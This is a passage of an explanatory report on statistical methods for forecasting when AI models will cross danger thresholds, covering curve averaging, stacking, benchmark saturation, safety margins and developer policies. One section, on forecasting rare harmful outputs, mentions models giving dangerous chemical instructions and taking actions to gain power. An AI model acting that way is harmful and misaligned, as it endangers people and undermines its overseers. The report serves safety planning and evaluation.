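The most common way to calculate weights from data is Bayesian model averaging. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, present it as a remedy for decisions that are riskier than the people making them think. For a forecast of when models will cross a threshold, the method is:

P(crossing by t) = Σ wₖ · P(crossing by t, if curve k is right)

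wₖ = P(data | curve k) · P(curve k) / Σⱼ P(data | curve j) · P(curve j)

P(curve k) is the prior probability, which the forecaster assigns before looking at the data. P(data | curve k) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed results averaged over all possible values of the curve's constants, with more plausible values counting for more. A curve with many constants could have produced many different sets of results, so it gives each set a lower probability. It gets a high weight only if its extra constants improve the fit enough to make up for this.

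With a large sample, the marginal likelihood is roughly proportional to e^(−BIC/2), where BIC is the Bayesian information criterion from the section on jumps. Suppose a forecaster has results for 14 AI models and gives an exponential and a hyperbola equal prior probabilities. If the hyperbola's extra constant doesn't improve the fit, the weights are 79 percent for the exponential and 21 percent for the hyperbola. If the hyperbola cuts the squared error by 10 percent, the weights are 64 and 36 percent, so both curves remain plausible in either case.

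The weights also depend on the prior for each curve's constants. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which making a vague prior ten times wider barely affects the fit but divides the model's probability by about ten. A hyperbola needs a prior for the date when it becomes infinite. If the data suggest a date within ten years, a forecaster who allowed for any date in the next century will give the hyperbola about a tenth of the odds that one who allowed only the next ten years would.

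Bayesian model averaging also assumes that one of the listed equations is true. If none is, the method still ends up putting all the weight on the equation closest to the truth as data accumulate. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and eight candidate bell curves centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. With 50 observations, the odds in favour of the curve centred on 3 over the one centred on 4 are typically about 150 to 1, although both are wrong.

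### Stacking

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which chooses the combination of curves that would have predicted held-out results best. The weights are the ones that maximise:

(1/n) · Σᵢ ln( Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(yᵢ) ), with every wₖ at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1

Here yᵢ is one of n results, and pₖ(yᵢ) is its probability density under curve k when the curve is fitted without that result. For forecasting, the held-out results should come after the ones used for fitting, as in Epoch AI's expanding-window tests.

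Suppose two curves each predict three results. Curve A gives the results densities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and curve B gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Stacking puts 61 percent of the weight on A. Bayesian model averaging puts 56 percent on A, because when the curves have no constants left to fit, it compares them by multiplying each curve's densities together. If the same pattern occurs ten times, stacking still gives A 61 percent, but Bayesian model averaging gives it 90 percent, and after 30 repetitions 99.9 percent. Stacking keeps both curves because each predicts some results better than the other does.

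Stacking also handles near-duplicate curves better than Bayesian model averaging does. When Yao and colleagues added copies of one bell curve to their list, Bayesian model averaging gave that curve more and more weight and its predictions got worse, while the stacked forecast stayed the same. An analyst forecasting AI capabilities can easily list five slightly different hyperbolas and one exponential. If all six start with equal prior probabilities, faster-than-exponential growth gets five times the prior weight of exponential growth, only because the analyst listed more versions of it. Anyone who sets the weights by hand can avoid this by dividing them first among families of curves and then within each family.

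In the team's simulations, stacking did best in most cases. In one simulation, the outcome depended on 15 variables but each candidate equation contained only one, and stacking beat six other methods even with small samples. When the true equation was among the candidates, most methods found it once they had enough data, but Bayesian model averaging did not, because of its priors.

Stacking is unstable with very little data. Yao and colleagues found that their estimates of predictive accuracy were poor with fewer than about five observations per constant. By that rule, a hyperbola with three constants needs at least 15 observations, and METR had only about a dozen leading models when the argument over *AI 2027* began.

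The gains from averaging can also be small. Draper's "Model averaging, maybe", a comment on the tutorial by Hoeting and colleagues, examines their example of sorting liver patients by risk. The death rate in the group labelled high-risk was 81 percent with averaging and 75 percent with a standard method of choosing one model, each with a margin of 5 or 6 points, so the difference could be chance. Draper expects averaging to help little when observations greatly outnumber the candidate variables. AI forecasters have few observations and many plausible curves, so they have more to gain from averaging but less data for calculating the weights.

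### What past data cannot tell the forecaster

Both methods weight curves by how well they match existing results. If two curves are nearly the same over that range, their weights relative to each other stay close to what they were in the prior, however much the curves differ later. In the Challenger example, Draper gave six equations equal prior probabilities. The data almost eliminated the one without a temperature effect. But the three that differed only in the exact shape of the S-curve ended up with 28, 29 and 30 percent, so the data hardly distinguished between them.

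A curve can also lose its advantage over the others as the forecast extends further ahead. An exponential may warrant a high weight in a six-month forecast and a low one in a three-year forecast, because a limit on compute might matter only in the third year. Weights from six-month backtests are suitable for a three-year forecast only if the relative accuracy of the curves stays about the same.

The true curve may not be on the list. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, stresses that a weighted mixture of predictions can't reproduce every kind of truth, a limit the method's inventors acknowledge. If growth stays exponential for a year and then doubles its pace, no mixture of a steady exponential and a hyperbola describes that path, so the forecaster has to add a curve with a break.

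Draper cites Cromwell's rule, that a possibility with a prior probability of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the data. This is a reason to list many curves, but nobody can list every possibility. Even for ten yes-or-no outcomes in a row, a fully general model has more than 1,000 free constants, far too many to estimate from ten observations. Draper's compromise is to add a curve if it would have a reasonable probability and its predictions would differ substantially from those of the curves already listed. By that standard, a capability forecast gains more from one logistic curve with a low ceiling than from a fourth exponential.

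Draper sees no way to decide how much probability to reserve for curves nobody has thought of, or which outcomes to assign it to. One partial answer is to leave the reserved probability unassigned to any outcome and report a range. If the listed curves give a 70 percent chance of crossing a threshold by some date and the forecaster reserves 10 percent for unlisted curves, the chance is between 63 and 73 percent.

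### A worked mixture

In this invented example, today's best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, and the dangerous level is 160 hours. The forecaster considers five curves. On the hyperbolic curve, the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Both logistic curves start at a pace that would double the time horizon in 4 months.

| Curve | Weight | Horizon in 6 months | Months until 160 hours |
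|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 4 months | 0.35 | 45 hours | 13.3 |
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 0.15 | 29 hours | 23.3 |
| Hyperbolic, doublings 10% shorter | 0.20 | 47 hours | 11.8 |
| Logistic, ceiling at 320 hours | 0.15 | 43 hours | 16.1 |
| Logistic, ceiling at 100 hours | 0.15 | 40 hours | never |

To find the chance of crossing by a given date, the forecaster adds up the weights of the curves that have crossed by then. Only the hyperbolic curve crosses within 12 months, so the chance is 20 percent. The faster exponential and the higher logistic curve also cross within 18 months, which raises it to 70 percent. By 24 months it is 85 percent, and it never rises further. The median is 13.3 months, when the running total passes 50 percent. The mean doesn't exist, because one of the curves never crosses.

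The weights are judgments, so the forecaster should check how much they affect the forecast. The next table keeps the five curves and changes only the weights. In the last three rows, the named curve gets 50 or 55 percent of the weight.

| Weights | By 12 months | By 18 months | By 24 months | Median | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 70% | 85% | 13.3 months | 15% |
| Equal | 20% | 60% | 80% | 16.1 months | 20% |
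| Mostly hyperbolic | 55% | 85% | 90% | 11.8 months | 10% |
| Mostly the slower exponential | 10% | 35% | 85% | 23.3 months | 15% |
| Mostly the ceiling at 100 hours | 5% | 35% | 45% | none | 55% |

The chance of crossing within two years is 80 to 90 percent in every row except the last. The chance of crossing within one year ranges from 5 to 55 percent, because it equals the weight given to the hyperbolic curve. The choice of weights, which is a matter of judgment, can therefore have little effect on the forecast for one deadline and almost entirely determine it for another.

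The example so far ignores uncertainty within each curve, which makes some results sensitive to small changes. If the hyperbolic curve's first doubling took 4.1 months instead of 4, it would cross after 12.1 months, and the chance of crossing within a year would fall from 20 percent to zero. If each finite crossing time is instead uncertain by about 20 percent in either direction, the chances become 22 percent by 12 months, 64 percent by 18 and 78 percent by 24. The same change in the first doubling then shifts the 12-month figure by only one percentage point. A forecast therefore needs both a distribution of dates for each curve and weights across the curves.

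The law of total variance can split the variance of the logarithm of the horizon on a chosen day into a part within each curve and a part between the curves. It can't split the variance of the crossing date, which is infinite here. If the standard deviation within each curve is half a doubling after one year and grows in proportion to time, differences between the curves account for 46 percent of the variance after six months, 56 percent after one year and 81 percent after two.

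New results will change the weights, but forecasters may learn a lot from them about the recent pace of progress and almost nothing about its ceiling. Suppose that in six months testers measure a horizon of 44 hours, with a typical error of half a doubling. Bayes' rule cuts the weight of the slower exponential from 15 to 8 percent. The weight of the curve that never reaches the threshold only moves from 15 to 16 percent, because that curve also predicts a horizon close to 44 hours.

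### What to average and what to report

Forecasters should average the probabilities of crossing by each date rather than the dates themselves. Averaging dates requires choosing a number for the curve that never crosses, and the result depends heavily on that choice. In the original example, the average is 31 months if the forecaster enters ten years for "never" and 16 years if the forecaster enters 100 years. Leaving out that curve gives 15.2 months but treats an eventual crossing as certain.

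Averaging the curves themselves causes similar problems. The weighted average of the five horizons becomes infinite after 40 months because the hyperbolic curve does, and this would happen even if that curve had a weight of only 1 percent. Averaging the logarithms of the horizons gives a path that crosses 160 hours after about 15 months. None of the five curves follows that path, and the single date hides the chance that models never reach 160 hours.

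The headline forecast should include the share that never crosses the threshold. That share depends on the threshold as well as the weights. It is 15 percent at 160 hours but 30 percent at 400 hours, which neither logistic curve reaches. Reporting only the median hides this difference. Both figures also assume that the fitted equations continue to hold. A new training method could raise the ceiling, and a forecaster who thinks that likely should include a curve on which growth stalls and then resumes.

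Each curve's result should appear next to the mixture. Draper considers this the minimum, since readers can then judge whether the combined result is sensible. A reader who rejects the hyperbolic curve, for example, needs the separate results to remove its 20 percent weight and divide the remaining weights by 0.8. Doing so lowers the chance of crossing within a year to zero, and the chance within 18 months from 70 to about 63 percent.

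### One flexible model instead of a list

Both Draper and Yao's team prefer, where possible, to build one larger model that contains the candidate equations as special cases. For scaling laws, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, did this by training a neural network to extrapolate curves. They wrote a program that generates artificial scaling curves. Some are smooth, some have one to three breaks, and some show double descent, meaning they fall, rise and then fall again. They trained the network on 1.6 million of these curves to take the first part of a curve and give a probability distribution for the rest. The trained network forecasts a real curve in one step, so researchers don't have to fit each equation separately or choose how many breaks to include.

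The network's typical error on 72 image-classification curves was about 2.8 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for the broken power law. Its probability distributions also scored better on average than those from standard Bayesian fits of single equations. On real curves with double descent, its error was 3.4 percent, compared with 4.7 percent for the broken power law. It did worse than a simpler equation on machine-translation curves, which the team attributes to the simplicity of those curves. Training the network on artificial curves that rise in the middle improved its forecasts of double descent but made its forecasts for language tasks slightly worse.

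The approach suits an analyst who has many short records of the same kind and wants uncertainty estimates quickly. But the analyst still chooses a prior by deciding which artificial curves to generate. In the curves Lee and colleagues generated, the hidden part never contains a new break when the visible part is falling smoothly, a choice that matters a great deal for danger forecasts. They reasoned that almost anything could happen after an unforeseen break, so allowing for one would make the forecasts too uncertain and less accurate.

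That is reasonable for planning the next training run, but in a forecast over several years it removes the possibility a forecaster most needs to consider. A narrow band from this network means the outcome is fairly certain if the current stretch of the curve continues. The tests also concern error and loss as training grows, so they don't show how well the method would extrapolate a time horizon by date.

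### Error bands from past forecast errors

Another approach is to measure how wrong similar forecasts have been, instead of using a list of curves. Farmer and Lafond did this with about 6,400 backtest forecasts for their 53 technologies, made for up to 20 years ahead. They rescaled each error to account for how much the technology usually fluctuated and how many years ahead the forecast was. The rescaled errors from very different technologies followed roughly the same distribution, which forecasters can use to set the error band for a new forecast. For solar panels, this method gave about a 5 percent chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

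Past forecast errors have the advantage of including the effects of changes that nobody modelled. Some of the 53 technologies had breaks in their trends, which made the errors larger. A good or bad year also tended to be followed by another of the same kind. Leaving this pattern out, as a textbook formula would, made the predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones.

The main weakness is the assumption that all the technologies follow the same kind of random process. AI progress may not belong in that group. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data, fell by a factor of about 2.3 each year, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 of their original 66 technologies because the records showed no statistically significant improvement. Excluding them fits the aim of studying technologies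 that improve, but it probably makes long stalls look rarer than they are.

The method also doesn't allow for a permanent ceiling. Suppose the horizon in the worked example has grown by three doublings a year for four years, with independent yearly shocks of about one doubling. The basic error formula from the last section gives a 39 percent chance that the horizon is above 160 hours after one year and a 94 percent chance after two, and the chance keeps rising towards 100 percent. The mixture gave 20 and 85 percent, then rose no further. Past errors are a good check on whether a mixture's near-term range is too narrow, but they provide little evidence about where growth will end.

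### Causal models of the inputs

A causal model forecasts compute, research labour and other inputs, then calculates their effect on capability. One form is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists two advantages of these networks: they show how later events depend on earlier ones, and analysts can update them when new evidence arrives.

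For example, suppose there is a 70 percent chance that compute keeps growing at its current pace. If it does, models have an 80 percent chance of crossing the threshold within 18 months, and if it doesn't, 40 percent. The overall chance is 68 percent. If companies then cancel their planned data centres, the forecast drops to 40 percent at once, whereas a curve fitted to test results would change only after new models came out. Causal models are also one of the few ways to justify a ceiling before one appears in the data.

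The disadvantage is that each link needs its own probability. Jackson and colleagues note that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to give well-calibrated estimates for them. A causal model also doesn't remove doubt about the equation. The ten oil models were all built from economic causes, yet their results differed from one another about as much as the scenarios did.

A causal model may also add less independent information than it seems to. While compute grows steadily, a model based on compute will tend to agree with a plain time trend and share its errors, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* found for Wright's law and Moore's law. Agreement between the two models therefore shouldn't make a forecaster much more confident. The causal model becomes more useful when there is a specific reason to expect an input to depart from its trend.

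### Weights from experts

Experts can set the weights directly, as the *AI 2027* forecasters did when they split most of their probability between an exponential and a faster curve. When the data can't distinguish the curves, forecasters have to rely on judgment, and an engineer who knows about chip supplies or training methods has information that test scores don't include.

Farmer and Lafond value expert opinion but warn that experts often share the same information, follow one another or have a stake in the answer. American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Expert accuracy is also hard to check, especially when experts assign weights to curves, because a single outcome rarely shows whether 20 percent was a better weight than 40.

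Draper suggests two ways to adjust the weights. One is to backtest the combined forecast and change the weights until its stated ranges contain the later results about as often as they should, but this needs a longer record than most AI measures have. The other is to start with equal weights, see whether the combined forecast looks realistic, and revise them if it doesn't. That can catch absurd results, but it also lets a forecaster change the weights until the date matches a prior opinion. Publishing the first set of weights along with the final one would at least make such changes visible.

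### Scenarios without probabilities

Some analysts prefer to present several futures without assigning probabilities. If the weights on the curves are little better than guesses, a figure such as 70 percent can seem more precise than it is. A short list of curves, with the date each one implies, shows how much the assumptions matter, and people who disagree about the weights don't have to settle on one set.

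Jackson and colleagues argue that such scenarios are hard to use for decisions such as choosing which protections to build first or where to set a threshold. Readers will assign their own weights to the scenarios and may put nearly all of the weight on the middle one. The Stanford group had warned against reading its reference scenario as a forecast. Draper found that one of the 11 other scenarios was quite close to what happened to oil prices, but anyone who relied only on the reference scenario had in effect given that one a weight of zero.

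Forecasters can compromise between giving one exact probability and giving none. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues for reporting bands of risk, together with the assumptions behind them. A forecaster with several curves can do something similar by publishing the results for every set of weights that seems defensible. In the worked example, the chance of crossing within 18 months would be 35 to 85 percent. In one of the two rows at 35 percent, models will probably cross within the following six months, while in the other they will probably never cross, so the forecaster should also publish the results for later dates.

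## From a benchmark trend to a danger threshold and a safety decision

A mixture of curves gives the chance that models will reach some score or time horizon by a given date. Safety policies, however, describe danger by its effects, such as helping a novice make a weapon or automating AI research. A forecaster therefore needs a second curve relating scores to effects, and has far less data to fit it.

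### From a score to expected harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to build this second curve for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each of their models multiplies four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The team estimated every factor for a world with almost no AI, using threat reports and past cases. It then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given level of performance on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to report. Nine security experts gave estimates for one kind of attack, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models prompted to act as experts supplied estimates on a larger scale, and a human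 expert checked these estimates for implausible values. The team then drew random values from all the estimates to get a distribution of total damage.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. A system that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks increased it much more. But the experts' estimates of AI's effect varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the curve is least certain at the high scores that matter most. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the human experts, and that gap also grew with difficulty. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

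Multiplying factors also multiplies their errors. Suppose experts think AI will multiply each of the four factors by 1.2 to 2. If the errors in the four factors are independent, total damage is multiplied by roughly 3.5 to 9.6. If the experts underestimate all four or overestimate all four, the range widens to 2 to 16.

The shape of the curve relating benchmark score to expected damage adds further uncertainty. In an invented example, the best model scores 40 percent on a hacking benchmark, and experts agree that AI at this level raises expected damage to 1.5 times what it would be without AI. The danger threshold is twice the damage without AI. In the table, s is the score in percent, and every curve passes through the two known points, with no added damage at a score of zero and 1.5 times the damage at 40 percent. The last two columns assume that the log-odds of the score rise at a constant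 rate of 1.5 or 1 a year.

| Damage relative to no AI | Score at which damage doubles | Months, faster trend | Months, slower trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0.5·(s/40)² | 57% | 5 | 8 |
| 1.5^(s/40) | 68% | 9 | 14 |
| 1 + 0.5·(s/40) | 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 1 + 0.75·s/(s + 20) | never | never | never |

Here the choice of damage curve can matter more than the choice of trend. Switching between the two trends in the score changes the date by 3 to 8 months. Switching from the first damage curve to the third changes it by 9 months on the faster trend and 14 months on the slower one. The fourth curve gives no date.

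Evaluators can sometimes measure a model's effect on novices directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in their success rates matches the wording of a threshold much more closely than any benchmark score does. But such trials are expensive and imprecise. If each group has 50 people, and 10 percent succeed without the model and 20 percent with it, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 24 percentage points. A developer that runs one trial per model will also have very few points to fit a trend to.

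Data from outside the laboratory can be just as hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted serious software flaws disclosed by 21 organisations. In April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, the count was 142 percent above its 2025 level. In May it was 262 percent above that level. Some of the rise may be due to spending rather than a jump in AI's ability to find flaws. Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

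### Benchmarks and workplaces

For automated research, the relevant effect is useful work inside an AI company. In November 2026, Naam compared time horizons converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's real work. At 80 percent reliability, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's.

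Naam also gives larger ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the companies' figures with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. These ratios imply workplace horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The smaller ratios are fairer because they compare more comparable figures.

A constant ratio between benchmark and workplace horizons would delay a forecast without changing the shape of the curve. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, workplace horizons are about 20 months behind the benchmark. A growing ratio would be more serious, because the workplace trend would have a longer doubling time. If workplace horizons double every eight months instead of every four, a threshold six doublings away takes four years to reach instead of two. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly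 from June to October than extrapolated, but four months of data from one company is too little to establish a growth rate.

OpenAI's own publications give a more mixed picture than the 12-minute figure. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A sequel on 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), examined where coding agents still perform unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Naam took Google's figure from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document describing that model.

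These statements can all be true, because a model can complete some very long tasks and still fail at many short ones. If the 46 percent and the 12 minutes describe the same kind of work, success at work seems to decline more gradually with task length than it does on METR's tasks. With the success curve that fits METR's tasks (β = 0.86), a model that completes 46 percent of tasks of nearly three hours would have an 80 percent horizon of about 28 minutes, more than twice OpenAI's figure of 12 minutes. Naam's gap would therefore be smaller at the 50 percent level than at the 80 percent level.

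Naam lists three objections from critics: the index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some workplace tasks may be impossible. Anthropic's lead could explain much of the larger ratios, but it can't explain the ratios for matched models. The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. If 15 percent of tasks can't be done as assigned, a model needs 94 percent success on the rest to reach 80 percent overall. On the same success curve, the impossible tasks cut the model's 80 percent horizon by four-fifths but its 50 percent horizon by only a third.

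The objection about the index also has some force, since nobody measured the longer horizons in the comparison directly. They were converted from index points to hours, and the slope of that conversion may change. The ratio may also exaggerate the difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than its two-minute ones. If the same is true of office work, a small improvement could raise a 12-minute horizon to 30 minutes and shrink the ratio by a factor of 2.5.

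Even so, a real gap probably remains, because developers train models most heavily on problems that a computer can check, and most benchmarks contain the same sort of problem. On METR's test of designing new evaluations, newer models have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year, according to Newsroom America. These ratings have no units, so they can't be extrapolated. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

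The workplace gap is a better reason to push back the predicted date of automated research than that of dangerous hacking. Research involves choosing directions and judging results that nobody can check quickly. An attacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked and can often try again, which makes hacking more like a benchmark.

### Tests that run out near the threshold

As models approach a threshold, they tend to solve nearly everything in the tests built to detect it. The results then show only that a model's ability is above some level, which statisticians call censored data. AISI had this problem when Mythos Preview solved the longest hacking tasks in AISI's tests, and Cotra attributed the wide interval around Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon to a nearly saturated test.

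A benchmark score gradually becomes less informative about ability as it approaches 100 percent. With the difficulty and slope that Epoch AI estimates for ARC-AGI, an error of one percentage point in the score corresponds to 0.2 index points of ability at a score of 50 percent, 1.6 points at 97 percent, and almost 5 points at 99 percent. At a rate of 14 points a year, that last error equals about four months of progress.

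The highest achievable score on a benchmark can also be well below 100 percent. Epoch AI caps the hacking benchmark ExploitGym at 65 percent, because the benchmark's creators estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of its flaws allow the required kind of attack. Under that cap, a model that scores 60 percent has solved about 92 percent of the tasks assumed to be solvable. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturation, which made the two models look similar. With newer, harder tests included, Epoch's index of cyber ability puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

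Treating censored results as exact ones can create a false plateau. Suppose horizons double every four months, from 1 hour to 32 hours over six models, but the test can't measure more than 8 hours. If the analyst records the last two models at 8 hours, a straight line through the logarithms gives a doubling time of 6.4 months. The remedy is to enter them as "at least 8 hours". In the fit, an ordinary result contributes the probability density of the measured value, while a censored result contributes the probability of any value above the limit:

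P(y > L) = 1 − Φ((L − a − b·t)/σ)

Here L is the logarithm of the limit, a + b·t is the trend line, σ is the typical error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This removes the false slowdown, but it can't restore the lost information. If the last two models had reached 64 and 500 hours, the analyst would have recorded the same results. The record is therefore least informative above the limit, where an acceleration would bring the threshold closer.

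Developers then have to rely on judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### Forecasting rare harmful outputs

Another kind of extrapolation predicts how often an existing model will do something harmful, rather than when a future model will be able to. A developer might test a few thousand prompts before release, while users will send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used the small test to predict how bad the worst prompt would be in a much larger set.

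For each test prompt, they estimated p, the probability that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. This can be tiny but still measurable, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. They then transformed it:

z = −ln(−ln p)

Their method comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records. It assumes that, among the highest values of z, the share of prompts above a given level falls exponentially as the level rises. The forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of that share, using only the most dangerous prompts in the test, and extends it. The largest z among n prompts then grows in proportion to ln(n), which means that the worst prompt follows a power law:

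−ln(p_max) = c·n^(−a)

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful response. If a, the slope of the tail, is 0.1, the worst of a million prompts has a chance of about one in 1,000. If a is 0.05, the chance is one in 18,000, and if a is 0.15, it is one in 135. Overestimating a by 0.05 therefore raises the forecast by a factor of about 7, and underestimating it by the same amount lowers the forecast by a factor of 18.

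In the team's experiments, the forecasts remained accurate when the number of prompts grew up to a thousandfold. The behaviours they forecast included giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. This extrapolation is better tested than most capability forecasts because the researchers could run the larger set of prompts and check the forecasts against the results.

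The assumption about the tail still limits the method's use. If one prompt in 100,000 belongs to a dangerous type unlike the rest, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99 percent chance of containing none of them, and the fitted line won't reflect them. The forecast also depends on later prompts resembling the test set, but attackers search for the dangerous ones. Each new model needs a new test, so the method can't predict when a capability will arrive.

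### Choosing when to act

A developer must decide how to act on a forecast. Suppose that safeguards cost $10 million to build now, and that a dangerous model without them would cause $250 million of damage. For simplicity, assume that safeguards prevent all the damage if built now, but arrive too late to prevent any if started later.

| Choice | Cost if a model crosses within a year | Cost if none does |
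|---|---|---|
| Build now | $10 million | $10 million |
| Wait | $250 million | nothing |

Building now is cheaper on average if the chance of crossing is above 10/250, or 4 percent. In the last section's mixture example, the chance of crossing within a year ranged from 5 to 55 percent depending on the weights given to the curves. Building is cheaper on average under every set of weights, so the developer doesn't need to decide which curve is right. If the damage were $50 million, the break-even chance would be 20 percent and the choice would depend on the weights.

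The same reasoning gives a date. Let E be the cost of each month that safeguards are ready too early, and L the cost of each month that they are late. Postponing completion by a month saves E if no model has crossed by then and costs L if one has. The two balance when:

P(crossed by the completion date) = E / (E + L)

If being a month late is as bad as being a month early, the developer should aim for the median. If being late is worse, it should aim for an earlier percentile. The next table uses the version of the worked mixture in which each crossing time is uncertain by about 20 percent.

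| Cost of a late month relative to an early one | Percentile to act on | Months until safeguards should be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50th | 15.2 |
| 3 times | 25th | 12.3 |
| 9 times | 10th | 10.5 |
| 19 times | 5th | 9.6 |
| 99 times | 1st | 8.2 |

A developer that thinks being late is nine times as bad as being early should therefore have its safeguards ready almost five months before the median date. If they take eight months to build, it has to start within about ten weeks.

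### The price of false alarms

Acting early also has drawbacks. Delaying a release keeps the model from people who would use it well, including those who fix software flaws. Staff who are building safeguards against one danger can't work on another. Warnings also lose credibility, because a developer that correctly acts on the 10th percentile of a forecast will be ready too early nine times out of ten. Epoch AI recounts that some sceptics noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and that the release of GPT-5.5 caused no catastrophe. A harmless release is some evidence against an alarm, but it can't show that the original odds were wrong.

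Serious harm from acting late also doesn't justify always planning around the steepest curve, because an analyst can always make a steeper one by moving the date when a hyperbola reaches infinity closer to the latest data point. Suppose someone adds a curve to the mixture that crosses the threshold in three months, and gives it a weight of 1 percent. Following the steepest curve would move the deadline from about 12 months to 3, while the 10th percentile would move only from 10.5 months to 10.4. An early percentile still accounts for fast curves, but weights them by their probability. The steepest-curve rule ignores those weights, so whoever proposes the most extreme curve sets the deadline.

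This protection weakens at very early percentiles. A developer that acts on the 1st percentile relies on the part of the distribution that the data constrain least, where a single curve with a small weight can determine the date. The developer could sensibly choose the percentile according to how disruptive the action is. Easy, reversible steps can start on a slight chance of danger, while halting development should require a larger one. Anthropic did something like this when it committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without waiting to establish that the model had crossed the research threshold.

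### What current rules ask for

Developers have included safety margins in their policies for several years, but have struggled to tie them to a forecast. Anthropic's first policy had a "scaling buffer", meant to ensure that a model that passed its tests would stay below the threshold even if scaled up sixfold. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer. Its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving smoothly, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

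The same increase in scale can produce very different gains in capability, so a fixed buffer in scale does not correspond to a fixed buffer in capability. Suppose a model scores 10 percent on a test of dangerous skills. If each tenfold increase in scale adds 1 to the log-odds, a sixfold increase raises the score to 19 percent. If each tenfold increase adds 3, the same sixfold increase raises the score to 53 percent. Setting the buffer therefore requires the same knowledge of the curve as forecasting does.

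The same 2024 update lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That trade-off is reasonable when progress is slow. But if horizons double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold between tests six months apart, compared with 1.7-fold between tests three months apart.

The wording of a threshold can matter as much as a margin. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its research threshold means AI doubling the rate of progress in overall capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates that doubling the rate of progress would take a four- to ninefold speed-up in research labour, so the two readings could give very different dates.

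The EU's Code of Practice is more explicit about requiring a forecast. Companies that sign it must estimate when they will exceed the highest risk tier they have already reached. They must also include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to account for uncertainty about the source of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The Code's examples include improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Because past accuracy is included, companies have a reason to record their forecasts and score them.

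The Code does not prescribe a curve, a percentile or a backtest, so a company could extend a single exponential, state that it assumed one, and give a range that reflects only the uncertainty in the doubling time. A more useful rule would require the company to give the date under several named curves and state the percentile on which it plans to act.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

Late in 2026, the debate turned to limits on development. According to Kaplan's summary, Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. Companies could apply such a limit without a forecast date, which is an advantage when OpenAI's loss may be falling seven times as fast as before. Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, called loss a natural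 measure to set limits around.

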